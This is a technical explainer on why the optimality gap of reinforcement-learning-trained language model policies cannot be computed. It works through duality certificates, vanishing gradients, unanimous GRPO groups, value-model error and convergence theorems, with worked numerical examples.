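# Why there is no computable measure of how close a policy trained by reinforcement learning is to optimal

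## What is a policy trained to do, and what would its distance from the optimum be?

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, a scoring rule rates the result, and the training procedure adjusts the system so that highly rated behaviour becomes more frequent. Engineers have long used the method for robots and game-playing programs, and developers now also use it to train large language models, the systems behind chat assistants and coding agents. A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. Reinforcement learning then makes it more likely to give answers that people prefer or that pass a check.

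During such a run, developers plot the average score against training time. The curve usually climbs, slows and goes flat. A flat curve may mean that the model is close to the best score it could reach, or that training has stalled far below that score. For a large model, nothing computed during training can distinguish the two cases.

Published work contains both kinds of plateau. In *Why2Speak* (2026), reinforcement learning did not meaningfully improve a model that had to decide when to intervene. To test whether the runs were too weak, the researchers ran a further experiment with much more usable training signal, and the plateau remained. That makes undertraining a less likely explanation, though some other change to the training might still have helped. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), gains levelled off during a long run at what would have looked like an end point, but effective training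 resumed after the team reset parts of the training setup.

### The training loop

A *prompt*, x, is the text a model receives, and a *response*, y, is the text it produces. The model writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and draws one of them. Multiplying the chosen tokens' probabilities gives π(y|x), the probability of that response to that prompt. Researchers call such a model a *policy*, a rule that gives each possible response to a prompt a probability. The rule depends on the model's weights, θ, which are billions of adjustable numbers.

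The score of a response is its *reward*, r(x, y). *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of failed training runs, sorts rewards by whether a learned model or a program assigns them. The learned model, called a *reward model*, is a second network that developers train on human comparisons. People pick the better of two responses to the same prompt, and the network learns to give the preferred response the higher score. A program, such as a unit test for code or an exact-match check against a known answer, gives a *verifiable reward*, usually 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise.

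Training against a reward model is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. Its reinforcement learning stage needs at least a policy and a reward model, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Most setups add a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage, the *reference policy*, and subtract a penalty from the reward when the trained policy drifts away from it. Many developers now omit this penalty when they train with verifiable rewards.

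One step of training is easiest to follow in numbers. Suppose the policy receives a maths problem and produces four responses, of which one is correct. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25. The correct response beats the average by 0.75 and each wrong one falls short by 0.25. These differences are estimates of the *advantage*, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour in the same situation. The training software then changes the weights according to

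θ ← θ + α · average of [ advantage × ∇ log π(y|x) ],

where ∇ log π(y|x) is the direction in which the weights must move to make response y more likely, and α is a small step size. Responses that scored above average become more probable and the others less so. The bracketed average is an estimate of the *policy gradient*, the direction of change that most increases expected reward. The software draws new responses from the changed policy and repeats the step, often thousands of times.

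Two refinements are the most widely used. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) takes several steps on each batch of responses. To keep one batch from moving the policy too far, it removes the incentive to push any sampled token's probability much beyond a fixed ratio of its old value. PPO also trains a value model to predict the reward still to come at each token, and uses this predicted average as the baseline for judging the policy's choices. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) keeps the limit on the ratio but drops the value model. It samples a group of responses to each prompt, as in the example above, and uses the group's average reward as the baseline, usually dividing each reward's difference from that average by the group's standard deviation.

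Both algorithms depend only on which sampled responses did better than the others, not on the best score a policy could reach.

### The optimality gap

The quantity that training tries to raise is the expected reward,

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ], with x drawn from the prompts and y drawn from π.

With a verifiable reward, J(π) is the *pass rate*: the probability that one sampled response to a randomly chosen prompt is correct. If π* stands for the best policy, the *optimality gap* of π is

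J(π*) − J(π).

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls a policy ε-optimal when this difference is at most ε. A developer who could compute this difference would know how much reward further training might add.

One half of the formula, J(π), is easy to estimate by drawing prompts, letting the policy respond, and averaging the rewards. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) did this every 100 training steps, with 16 responses to each of 1,000 held-out prompts. Each prompt's average reward lies between 0 and 1, so the standard error of the overall average, as an estimate for the whole population of such prompts, is at most about 0.016. More prompts would reduce it.

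The other half, J(π*), is the maximum over every policy in the set, nearly all of which nobody has trained or ever will. Sampling from π shows only how π behaves. If a developer trains another policy and it reaches a pass rate of 0.7, then J(π*) is at least 0.7, up to sampling error. A hundred more policies that reach only 0.7 would not change that bound. Measuring more policies can raise the lower bound on J(π*), but limiting how large the gap could be requires an upper bound.

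The gap also depends on what counts as reward. Adding a penalty for moving away from the reference policy changes the objective and therefore the optimal policy. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes a reward model as a proxy for a true reward that nobody can query directly, so a policy with no gap under the reward model could still be poor under the true reward.

### Three optima

"The best policy" has at least three meanings in this field, and the same model can have a different distance from each.

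Huang and colleagues use the broadest definition of the optimum, the best policy among all possible rules from prompts to response probabilities, whether or not any network could implement it. With verifiable rewards, this optimum is often easy to identify. If each prompt has at least one response that passes the check, the best policy always gives such a response, so the maximum reward is 1 and the gap is 1 minus the pass rate. This distance is computable, but it is a poor measure of how well training went, because the optimum is in effect a lookup table with an acceptable answer to every problem. A small model that solves 60 percent of a set of hard maths problems is 0.4 away from that optimum, whether its training went very well or badly.

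A narrower optimum is the highest expected reward that the network can reach, or approach, under any setting of its weights, with the architecture held fixed. This value may be well under 1, since a network of a given size may have no setting that solves every problem. Developers would most like to know this number, because a policy close to it needs a larger network or a longer allowance of tokens to improve, while a policy far below it needs better training of the existing network.

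The *recipe ceiling* is the level at which a particular training setup would flatten out if training continued indefinitely. Khatri and colleagues estimated such ceilings by fitting an S-shaped curve to the pass rate as computation grew, and found that different setups level off at different heights. In their experiments, the software that generated responses and the software that updated the weights computed slightly different probabilities for the same tokens, mostly because of numerical differences in the network's last layer. When the researchers had both programs compute that layer at higher precision, the fitted ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61, with the same model size and training problems.

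For any one objective and set of prompts the order is fixed:

recipe ceiling ≤ best the network can represent ≤ best of all policies.

When a run with the less precise arithmetic has settled at 0.52, its distance from its recipe ceiling is zero. If the fitted figure of 0.61 is right, the run is at least 0.09 below the best that the network can represent, and the gap may be much more. If every problem has an answer the check accepts, the run is 0.48 below the best of all policies. An engineer looking only at the run's flat curve would see only the first of these three distances.

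The recipe ceiling is itself an extrapolation. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) warns that the plateau typically appears only late in training, far beyond what most runs with limited computing budgets reach. A run whose improvement has slowed may not have reached the limit of its recipe, let alone that of the network.

From here on, unqualified "optimal" means the best policy the network can represent, because the decision to keep training depends on the distance to that policy.

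### What a certificate looks like

Some branches of optimisation have a standard way to bound the optimality gap without knowing the optimum. They compute a *certificate*, a number guaranteed, with certainty or with a stated probability, to be at least as large as the gap. An upper bound on the optimum is enough to produce one, because the gap cannot exceed that bound minus the current value.

The textbook case is *linear programming*, which maximises a weighted sum of variables under constraints that are also weighted sums. Bettiol (2026), in *Lecture 14/15*, works through an example with two variables:

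maximise 2x₁ + 3x₂

subject to

- 4x₁ + 8x₂ ≤ 12
- 2x₁ + x₂ ≤ 3
- 3x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 4
- x₁ ≥ 0 and x₂ ≥ 0.

Suppose a workshop makes two products, which earn 2 and 3 per unit, from three materials in limited supply. One plan is to make x₁ = 0 units of the first product and x₂ = 1.5 units of the second. This plan satisfies every constraint and earns 4.5. Is that close to the best possible plan?

The constraints limit how far the proposal can be from the optimum. Since neither variable is negative, 2x₁ + 3x₂ can never exceed 4x₁ + 8x₂, which the first constraint caps at 12. No plan earns more than 12, so the proposal is at most 7.5 short. This certificate is valid but weak. Adding the first two constraints and dividing by 3 gives a better bound, 2x₁ + 3x₂ ≤ 5, so the proposal is at most 0.5 short. Neither bound requires solving the problem or examining any other plan.

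The same method works if we multiply the constraints by any non-negative numbers y₁, y₂ and y₃ and add them up. If the combined coefficient of x₁ is at least 2 and that of x₂ is at least 3, the combined right-hand side, 12y₁ + 3y₂ + 4y₃, is an upper bound on what any plan can earn. Mathematicians call multipliers that meet these conditions a *feasible dual solution*. In the workshop, the multipliers act as prices for the materials. If the materials in each product cost at least as much as the product earns, no plan can earn more than the whole stock is worth at those prices.

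Finding the mixture with the smallest bound is itself a linear program, called the *dual* of the original. Here the solution is y₁ = 5/16, y₂ = 0 and y₃ = 1/4, which gives a bound of 19/4, or 4.75. The plan x₁ = 1/2, x₂ = 5/4 earns exactly this much, which proves that it is optimal and that the first proposal was 0.25 short.

That a feasible dual solution always gives an upper bound is the theorem of *weak duality*, and its proof takes one line. Write the problem as: maximise cᵀx subject to Ax ≤ b and x ≥ 0. Then for any multipliers y ≥ 0 with Aᵀy ≥ c,

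cᵀx ≤ yᵀAx ≤ yᵀb.

*Strong duality* means that when both programs have feasible solutions, their optimal values are equal, so the bound can reach the optimum. The difference between the current plan's value and the current bound is the *duality gap*, which solvers use to decide when to stop. The barrier method in Gurobi, a commercial solver, stops when the relative gap falls below a tolerance, 10⁻⁸ by default, according to the documentation page *BarConvTol*.

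Even here, the software never measures the optimality gap directly. *The smoothed duality gap as a stopping criterion*, which treats a wider class of convex problems, lists the optimality gap as uncomputable and compares several computable upper bounds on it. For reinforcement learning, it would therefore be enough to have a valid bound that is not too loose.

It is instructive to write the language model's problem in the same form. Fix one prompt x and treat the probabilities π(y|x) as the variables. Expected reward is then a weighted sum of them, the constraints are that they add up to 1 and that none is negative, and the result is a linear program. Its dual has a single variable λ:

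minimise λ subject to λ ≥ r(x, y) for every response y.

A certificate for this prompt is therefore any number that no response's reward exceeds. For a 0-or-1 reward, λ = 1 always works, and it leads back to the lookup table. For a reward model, finding a tight λ requires knowing the highest score the network gives any text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and responses of 1,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ texts. The duality theorem still holds, as it did for the workshop, but the dual now has one constraint for each of those texts.

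This program also concerns only the best of all policies. Finding the best policy that the network can represent requires optimising over the weights θ, and expected reward is no longer linear in those variables. Jamieson's *Policy Gradient Methods, the NPG, CPI & TRPO* shows that it need not even be concave, so the surface may lack the single-hill shape that the usual guarantees of convex optimisation require. A dual program with a matching optimum is therefore not guaranteed.

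### Comparison in place of a certificate

Ju and Lan (2024), in *Strongly-Polynomial Time and Validation Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods*, note that linear programming gives its users both the value of the current solution and a duality gap for tracking progress. Users of other reinforcement learning methods typically judge a solution against competing algorithms or a threshold fixed in advance, such as human performance or prior knowledge of the task. Ju and Lan write that these comparisons come "with no certificate of optimality". They conclude that it is hard to tell when a policy is good enough, especially in new and complex environments. Those are also the environments where a trustworthy baseline is least likely to exist.

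Estimates of the current policy's value can also be noisy. In general reinforcement learning, the reward of one episode can vary enormously, and researchers commonly repeat training with only three or five random seeds because each run is so expensive. A reported difference between two algorithms may therefore be partly due to luck. For language models with fixed prompts and 0-or-1 rewards, measuring one finished policy is less noisy, as the standard error above suggests, but a second training run of a large model costs as much as the first.

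Ju and Lan's remedy, the advantage gap function, does bound the distance from the optimum for problems with finitely many states and actions, but their description of practice still fits large language models. Khatri and colleagues, in one of the most careful studies of the subject, compare their recipe's fitted curve with those of four published alternatives and present it as the best of those they tried. For runs in which the solve rate stays flat although some reward is coming in, Verma's troubleshooting guide recommends first checking whether the task is reachable at all. That amounts to asking where the network's optimum lies, which an engineer has to answer by judgement or further experiments.

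Such comparisons can put a lower bound on the gap, but not an upper bound. If a rival with the same architecture scores 0.09 higher on the same prompts, the gap is at least 0.09, give or take sampling error. If no rival scores higher, the gap may be zero, or every known training recipe may fall far short of the optimum.

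## Why do reward curves, losses and gradients not show the distance?

At each step, training software usually logs the average reward, the loss that the optimiser minimises, the size of the gradient and, in PPO, the error of the value model. Most dashboards also plot the policy's *entropy* and its *KL divergence* from the reference policy. Entropy is high when the policy spreads its probability over many responses and low when it concentrates on a few. KL divergence measures, in nats, how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's. These numbers work well for catching broken runs, but they don't measure the optimality gap. An example small enough to work out by hand shows most of the reasons.

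### A policy with two responses

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, a good one with reward 1 and a bad one with reward 0. The policy has a single weight, θ, and gives the good response with probability

p = σ(θ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)).

Expected reward is p. It approaches 1 as θ grows, so the gap is 1 − p.

The policy gradient is the average of advantage times ∇ log π. With probability p the policy draws the good response, which has advantage 1 − p and whose log-probability has slope 1 − p in θ. With probability 1 − p it draws the bad one, with advantage −p and slope −p. Therefore

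dJ/dθ = p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

The value of p(1 − p) is 0.000999 at both p = 0.001 and p = 0.999. The gradient is tiny for the first policy because it almost never produces the successful response it would have to learn from, and for the second because it succeeds nearly every time and has almost nothing left to gain.

The other quantities on the dashboard have the same symmetry:

| Quantity | p = 0.001 | p = 0.999 |
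|---|---|---|
| Optimality gap | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| Mean reward | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| Gradient | 0.000999 | 0.000999 |
| GRPO loss at the first step on a batch | 0 | 0 |
| Chance that 16 samples all earn the same reward | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| Squared error of a perfect value model | 0.000999 | 0.000999 |
| Entropy (nats) | 0.0079 | 0.0079 |
| KL divergence from a reference policy with p = 0.5 (nats) | 0.685 | 0.685 |

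Mean reward is the only logged number that separates the two policies, and we can calculate the gap from it only because we know that the best possible reward is 1. We can train two networks, A and B, on two such prompts until each has p = 0.999 on the first prompt and p = 0.001 on the second. Both then have a mean reward of 0.5. Network A has a separate weight for each prompt, so it could reach 1, and its gap is 0.5. Network B has no weight that affects the second prompt, so it can reach at most 0.5005, and its gap is 0.0005. Sampling can't distinguish the networks because they give every response the same probability. Their gradients are also similar in length, about 0.0007 for A and 0.0005 for B. An engineer could tell the networks apart by reading the code when there are only two weights, but not when there are billions of weights that all prompts share.

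The logged reward may not be the pass rate. *SPEED-RL* (2025) points out that prompts with a pass rate of 0% or 100% contribute nothing to the gradient, so software can drop them without changing the gradient. If a policy solves 90% of its prompts every time and the other 10% half the time, its pass rate is 0.95, but the average over the prompts left after filtering is about 0.5. Some setups also subtract the KL penalty before logging the reward, so the curve can fall while the pass rate rises.

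### The surrogate loss

In ordinary supervised learning, a falling loss means that the model fits a fixed set of data better. A falling loss in PPO or GRPO does not mean this, because each batch of responses has its own loss function. Ignoring clipping and any KL term, the loss is the negative average of ρ × A, where A is a response's advantage and ρ is its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it.

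As Lambert explains, the ratio ρ equals 1 at the first gradient step on each batch, since the policy has not yet changed. GRPO's advantages are differences from the group's average, so they add up to zero, and the loss at that step is therefore zero throughout training. (In implementations that weight every token equally, long responses count for more, which leaves a small remainder.) The policy still learns, because the optimiser uses the slope of the loss rather than its value. Many language-model runs take only one step per batch, so their plotted loss stays at or near zero. Their *clip fraction*, the share of samples whose ratio has left the permitted range, stays at zero too.

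When a run takes several steps per batch, the surrogate does move, but not always in the same direction as the reward. In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (2018), Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues trained small networks to control simulated robots, using PPO and its predecessor TRPO. They then compared the surrogate with the true reward along the direction of each update, estimating the reward at each point from a million recorded actions. The two agreed fairly well early in training, but later, steps that raised the surrogate often lowered the reward. Much larger samples largely removed the mismatch for TRPO but not for PPO.

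### Small gradients far from the optimum

The symmetry of the two-response example carries over to real models. For any single prompt with a 0-or-1 reward, Suk and Duan (2026), in *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR*, write the gradient as

∇J = J(1 − J) × (g⁺ − g⁻),

where g⁺ is the average of ∇ log π over the policy's correct responses and g⁻ the average over its incorrect ones. In the example, g⁺ − g⁻ is exactly 1. In a language model it can be anything, but the factor J(1 − J) still shrinks the gradient at both ends. Suk and Duan also note that much of the theory of language-model training proves only that the gradient becomes small. For a surface with more than one hill, that is a weaker result than a bound on the reward.

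Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, had proved a version that covers any bounded reward, including a reward model's scores. Scaled so that rewards lie between −1 and 1, their theorem reads

‖∇J(x)‖ ≤ 6 × L × κ × s^(2/3),

where J(x) is the expected reward on prompt x, L is the response length, κ measures how strongly the network's outputs react to its weights, and s is the standard deviation of the reward across the policy's own responses to x. If all the likely responses earn nearly the same reward, the gradient nearly vanishes, whether that reward is excellent or terrible. A corresponding bound holds for PPO.

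The team measured how often this happens on GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, using two small language models, GPT-2 and T5-base. In three datasets, many prompts had a low average reward with almost no spread, and reinforcement learning barely raised the reward on these prompts. On NarrativeQA, which asks questions about stories, the correlation between a prompt's initial spread and the change in its reward was 0.48 under reinforcement learning and 0.05 under supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example answers.

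Those results could also have come from drawing too few samples to find the good responses. Razin and colleagues therefore built classification tasks with so few possible answers that they could compute the gradient exactly. They first taught a network to spread its probability over several labels, then rewarded a label outside that set. Even with exact gradients, reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward in reasonable time, while supervised training reached one quickly.

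On NarrativeQA, reinforcement learning alone ended at a training reward of 0.10. With a phase of supervised fine-tuning first, the same network under the same reward reached 0.54, so the first run's optimality gap was at least 0.44. Raising the learning rate or the sampling temperature did not fix this. A shorter supervised phase, with 40 percent of the usual steps on 1 percent of the labelled prompts, led to 96 percent of the reward reached with the full phase. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments used small models and no reward learned from human preferences.

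GRPO reduces the effect because it divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation. Suk and Duan calculate that its gradient shrinks with √(J(1 − J)) rather than J(1 − J), which is about 0.03 instead of 0.001 at a pass rate of either 0.001 or 0.999. This rescaling may also do harm, because in their analysis GRPO's steps become too large as the pass rate approaches 1. They suggest this as a reason why some runs stall before reaching 1.

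### Groups without a signal

The figure of 0.03 assumes very large groups, but real groups often have 8 or 16 responses. If all the responses in a group fail, or all succeed, every reward equals the group's average and every advantage is zero. Apart from any KL term, the prompt then contributes nothing to the update, whether the policy cannot solve it or has mastered it.

For pass rate p and group size g, the probability of such a unanimous group is

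p^g + (1 − p)^g.

The chance that all 16 responses fail at a pass rate of 1% is 0.99¹⁶, or 85%, and the chance that all 16 succeed at a pass rate of 99% is the same. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) derives the pass rate below which, in most groups, the responses either all fail or all succeed. That rate is about 4% for groups of 16 and about 8% for groups of 8.

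Groups with both correct and incorrect responses do produce an update, but its size doesn't show how close the policy is to optimal either. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that a group with k correct responses out of G moves the weights along the difference between its correct and incorrect responses, multiplied by √(k(G − k))/G. For a group of 16, the multiplier is 0.24 whether one response is correct or 15 are. In the two-response example, the GRPO update averaged over all possible groups is about 0.004 at both p = 0.001 and p = 0.999, an eighth of the large-group value.

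Unanimous groups are common in practice. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reports the logs of a standard run on MATH, a set of competition problems, with 8 responses per group. Of 16,882 training steps, 58.8 percent produced groups in which every response received the same reward, and the share rose from 53.6 percent early in the run to 61.8 percent late. The share would rise if the model came to solve more of its problems on every attempt, but also if it was losing the ability to solve the hard ones. The rewards distinguish these cases, but an all-zero group does not show whether the network could ever solve the problem.

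Verma advises practitioners to log the share of unanimous groups from the first step, because learning can stop "even if the dashboard looks fine". This is a good way to detect a stall, but it helps less with judging how far the policy is from optimal. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes a safety-training experiment in which GRPO showed no learning on a set of 30 prompts but did learn when the researchers enlarged the set to 1,000. They suspect that the small set had filled up with unanimous groups, since the run returned to each prompt about 80 times, but they did not report the share. Whatever the cause, the first curve was flat because of the choice of prompts, not because the network had reached its limit.

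Some prompts, however, improve slowly even with plenty of signal. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) counted how often hard prompts produced a usable group of 8. Prompts that improved slowly contributed to an average of 2.14 steps per run, compared with 3.13 for prompts the model could learn and 5.26 for easy ones. Yet every one of the 156 prompts in the analysis had signal in at least one of the five runs, and 35 of them (22.4 percent) had at least as much signal as the average learnable prompt and still improved slowly. An engineer who sees many mixed groups and a flat reward therefore cannot conclude that the policy has reached its best.

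### Noise in the gradient

This section has mostly discussed the true gradient, which is averaged over every response the policy might give. Training software only estimates that gradient from one batch, and the estimate can be poor.

Ilyas and colleagues measured how poor the gradient estimates are in robot-control tasks. Their runs used about 2,000 recorded actions per update, a usual number at the time. For a simulated humanoid, they also computed a near-exact gradient from ten million actions and compared its direction with that of the usual estimates. They used *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. The similarity was low, and sometimes zero or negative. It fell as training went on and was lower on harder tasks. The policies still kept improving and were far from the maximum reward, so a gradient that looks like noise is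 not evidence that training has finished.

Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, have since turned this finding into a formula. For a batch of B attempts at a task, the expected similarity to the true gradient is approximately

c / √(1 + ν/B).

Here c is the similarity that an infinitely large batch would reach, and ν, the *noise scale*, is the variance of a one-attempt estimate divided by the squared length of the average estimate. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the noise scale of GRPO's estimates rose from 144 for attempts of 5 actions to 4,032 for attempts of 200. With a batch of 1,024 and no bias (c = 1), the similarity would be 0.94 in the short task and 0.45 in the long one. The poor estimates of 2018 seem consistent with using small batches on long tasks, and larger batches fix that part of the problem.

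The formula also implies that noise inflates the logged gradient norm. On average, the squared length of a batch's gradient is 1 + ν/B times that of the average estimate. In the long HalfCheetah task this factor is about 4.9, so the plotted norm is more than twice the true one. Even if the true gradient were zero, the plotted norm would be positive, because random errors do not cancel completely in a finite batch. Near an optimum, the curve may therefore settle at a level that depends on the batch size.

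Wei and colleagues measured gradients only in control tasks, although they also trained language models. Two other studies suggest that language models have the same trouble. *GradAlign* (2026) used a maths model with 1.5 billion weights and scored each training problem by how similar its gradient was to that of a validation set. It computed every score twice with fresh samples, and the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.30 with 32 responses per problem, and at 0.79 with 512. *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) compared GPT-2's gradient on a number puzzle with a control whose true average is zero. The two looked alike with 256 responses and separated only as the number of responses grew towards 2,048.

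### The error of the value model

The training loss of PPO's value model measures how accurately it predicts the reward of the *current* policy, so the loss can be low even when the policy is bad. If the policy always fails and gets a reward of 0, a value model that always predicts 0 is perfectly accurate.

When rewards are 0 or 1 and the pass rate is p, even a perfect prediction made before the response begins has an average squared error of p(1 − p), because the outcome is still random. This minimum error is largest when p is one half and falls towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1. The value loss may well rise as the pass rate climbs from 10 to 50 percent, even though nothing has gone wrong.

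The loss can also be low while the predictions are bad. Ilyas and colleagues found that their value networks fitted their training targets well, even on new data, but were off by about 50 percent compared with the rewards that actually followed. The targets came partly from the network's own earlier predictions, a common practice in reinforcement learning called *bootstrapping*. The prediction for one moment is used as part of the target for the moment before.

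The usual check on bootstrapped predictions is the *Bellman error*, the difference between the predicted value now and the next reward plus the predicted value one step later. A correct value function makes it zero everywhere. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, explain why a small Bellman error can nevertheless hide a large *value error*, the difference between predicted and true value. If Δ is the value error now and Δ′ the value error one step later, then

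Bellman error = Δ − γ × (average of Δ′),

where γ is the discount factor, a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Errors in the same direction cancel. With γ = 0.99, predictions that are 100 too high everywhere have a Bellman error of only 1. In general, an average Bellman error of 1 is compatible with an average value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

The cancellation also occurs in practice. On simulated-robot tasks, Fujimoto and colleagues trained value functions in three ways, each using data from a million actions by the policy being evaluated. The method that minimised the Bellman error directly achieved the lowest Bellman error but typically the highest value error. The two errors still correlated strongly among value functions trained by the same method on the policy's own data. When the data came from a different policy, the value error could be large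 even when the Bellman error was near zero.

Language-model training usually sets γ to 1, so equal errors in consecutive value estimates cancel completely until the last token. Suppose a response has 1,000 tokens and the value model's estimate is 0.5 too high before each token. The Bellman error is then zero at the first 999 tokens and 0.5 at the last, an average of 0.0005. Implementations can avoid this by training the value model directly on the final reward, as Wei and colleagues did.

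An inaccurate value model may still help the policy learn. In the 2018 experiments, policies trained without any baseline earned almost ten times less reward. Wei and colleagues' measurements help explain this. In HalfCheetah, relying on the value model usually made the gradient less noisy but always tilted it away from the true direction. In their maths runs, the best version of PPO beat GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points with batches of 4 and 16 responses, but GRPO matched or beat it at 1,024. So the value model's error is a poor guide even to how well training is going, and it contains no information about the best policy.

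### Entropy and KL divergence

Entropy normally falls during training as the policy settles on particular responses. A policy that always gives the same response stops learning because it has no different responses to compare, but that response may be wrong, as in the left-hand column of the table. An optimal policy can also have high entropy. If a prompt has 100 correct responses, a policy that chooses evenly among them has an entropy of 4.6 nats and a gap of zero.

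Adding a reward for high entropy does not reliably help a stuck policy either. Razin and colleagues tried it on NarrativeQA at three strengths, and the training reward fell from 0.10 to 0.08, 0.02 and 0.01. They had expected this because a language model has so many possible responses that encouraging variety is unlikely to steer it towards good ones. Some researchers extrapolate a run's final reward from its falling entropy, but this predicts only where that training recipe will plateau.

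KL divergence from the reference policy measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, not how far it is from optimal. Both policies in the table started at p = 0.5 and are now 0.685 nats from the start, but one almost always gives the good response and the other almost always gives the bad one. A plot labelled "KL" may also show a different divergence. The sample code in Lambert's book logs an approximate KL divergence between the current policy and the one that generated the batch, which measures only the change over the last few steps and can be close to zero at any stage of training.

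## What do the convergence theorems prove?

Mathematicians have proved that several policy-gradient methods eventually close the optimality gap, and for some methods they have also proved how fast. No metric on a training dashboard measures this gap, and a developer can rarely calculate it from the proven speed and the number of steps taken. Most of the bounds contain a constant that depends on the best policy, which the developer does not know, and the bounds hold under conditions that the training of large language models does not meet.

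### From a small gradient to a small gap

Jamieson gives a short proof that expected reward is not concave in the weights. Suppose a reward of 1 requires two correct decisions in a row, such as two correct tokens, and a separate weight controls each decision. Expected reward is then the product of the probabilities that each decision is correct. At one setting of the weights, both probabilities are 3/4, so the expected reward is 9/16. At the opposite setting, both are 1/4, so it is 1/16. Halfway between, both are 1/2, so it is 4/16. A concave function would be at least 5/16 there, the average of its values at the two ends.

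Without concavity, the general theory of gradient ascent guarantees much less. Let L be a limit on how abruptly the gradient can change. A step of size 1/L then raises expected reward by at least ‖∇J‖²/(2L). The total rise cannot exceed J* − J₀, the gap at the start, so the gradient cannot stay large forever. After T steps,

smallest ‖∇J‖² so far ≤ 2L(J* − J₀) / T.

This proves only that training reaches a place where the surface is nearly flat. Theorems about the optimum need a further property, *gradient dominance*:

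J* − J(θ) ≤ C × ‖∇J(θ)‖ for every setting θ of the weights.

When an objective has this property, every point with zero gradient is a global maximum, even if the objective is not concave. As gradient ascent drives the gradient toward zero, the gap between the policy's return and the optimal return must shrink too. If a developer knew C, the product C × ‖∇J‖ would give a guaranteed upper bound on that gap.

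In the two-response example from the previous section, the gap is exactly the gradient divided by p, the probability of the good response. The gap is therefore about equal to the gradient when p = 0.999 and 1,000 times the gradient when p = 0.001. Computing the gap from the gradient requires knowing p, and much of the theory below has the same requirement.

### Weights that several situations share

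Reinforcement learning theory describes a task as a set of *states*. The policy chooses an *action* in each state. For a language model, a state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and an action is the next token. The simplest kind of policy is a table with a separate entry for every action in every state.

*Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (Bhandari and Russo, 2019) gives conditions under which every flat place is a global optimum. *Policy improvement* means choosing, in each state, the action that would be best if the current policy were followed afterwards. The main condition is that improving any policy in the available set gives another policy in the set. It is not enough for the set to contain the optimal policy. A full table meets the condition, and so do some classic problems in control and optimal stopping.

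Their counterexample has two states, left and right. Staying left costs 1 per period, staying right costs nothing, and moving either way costs 2. With enough weight on the future, the best policy is to go right and stay there. Now suppose the policy has a single weight θ, the probability of choosing "right" in either state. Apart from the first period, the expected cost per period is

(1 − θ)(1 + 3θ).

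This is 1 at θ = 0, rises to 4/3 at θ = 1/3, and falls to 0 at θ = 1. If later periods dominate the total, a run that starts well below 1/3 moves to θ = 0 and stays there, even though θ = 1 is available and optimal. Policy improvement at θ = 0 would select staying put in both states, but that requires different behaviour on the left and on the right, which one shared weight cannot produce.

Language models share their weights across all prompts and partial responses, so there is no general reason to expect the set of policies they can represent to be closed under policy improvement. Bhandari and Russo also bound the gap at points where the gradient is zero when the set is only approximately closed, but the bound depends on how far an improved policy can lie outside the set. For a large network, that distance is as hard to determine as the gap itself. Bhandari and Russo also don't address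 exploration or how to estimate gradients from samples.

### Coverage of the states that matter

Even with a full table, training can go wrong if it seldom visits the states where the reward lies. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) measures this danger with the *distribution mismatch coefficient*, D. It is the largest ratio, across all states, between the share of time the best policy spends in a state and the probability that a training episode starts there. If the best policy spends 10 percent of its time in a state where only one episode in 10,000 begins, D is at least 1,000.

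For a table whose entries are the probabilities themselves, they proved that

gap ≤ D / (1 − γ) × G,

where γ is the discount factor and G is the largest first-order gain available from moving towards any other policy. G plays the part of the gradient norm. Anyone who could evaluate all three factors would have a certificate, but D depends on where the best policy goes.

A policy can be far from optimal and still have a tiny gradient, so the coefficient is not just a weakness of the proof. Agarwal and colleagues describe a chain of H + 2 states with a reward only at the far end, and a policy that chooses the forward action with probability below 1/4 in every state. For long enough chains, the gradient at such a policy is at most (1/3)^(H/4). With H = 600, that is less than 10⁻⁷¹, while the gap from optimal is at least 75 in a task where the reward is at most 1 per step. This bound applies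 to the exact gradient, and a gradient estimated from samples would almost certainly be zero.

Jamieson points out that a small D requires being able to restart the task from well-chosen states. A language model can start from any partial response, since a state is only text, but ordinary training starts from prompts alone. Every later state then has a starting probability of zero, so D is infinite. A sharper version of the bound replaces the starting probabilities with the probabilities that the current policy visits each state. The ratio in this version is still more than 10⁴⁵ if the best policy always writes one particular response of 1,000 tokens and the current policy gives each of those tokens a probability of 0.9.

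The ratio is far smaller if many responses earn the top reward, because the comparison can use whichever optimal policy is closest to the current one. For a 0-or-1 reward, the ratio for a prompt is at most 1 divided by the policy's pass rate on that prompt. A developer can estimate this bound if the policy ever succeeds. On prompts where hundreds of samples have all failed, the ratio could be a thousand or infinite.

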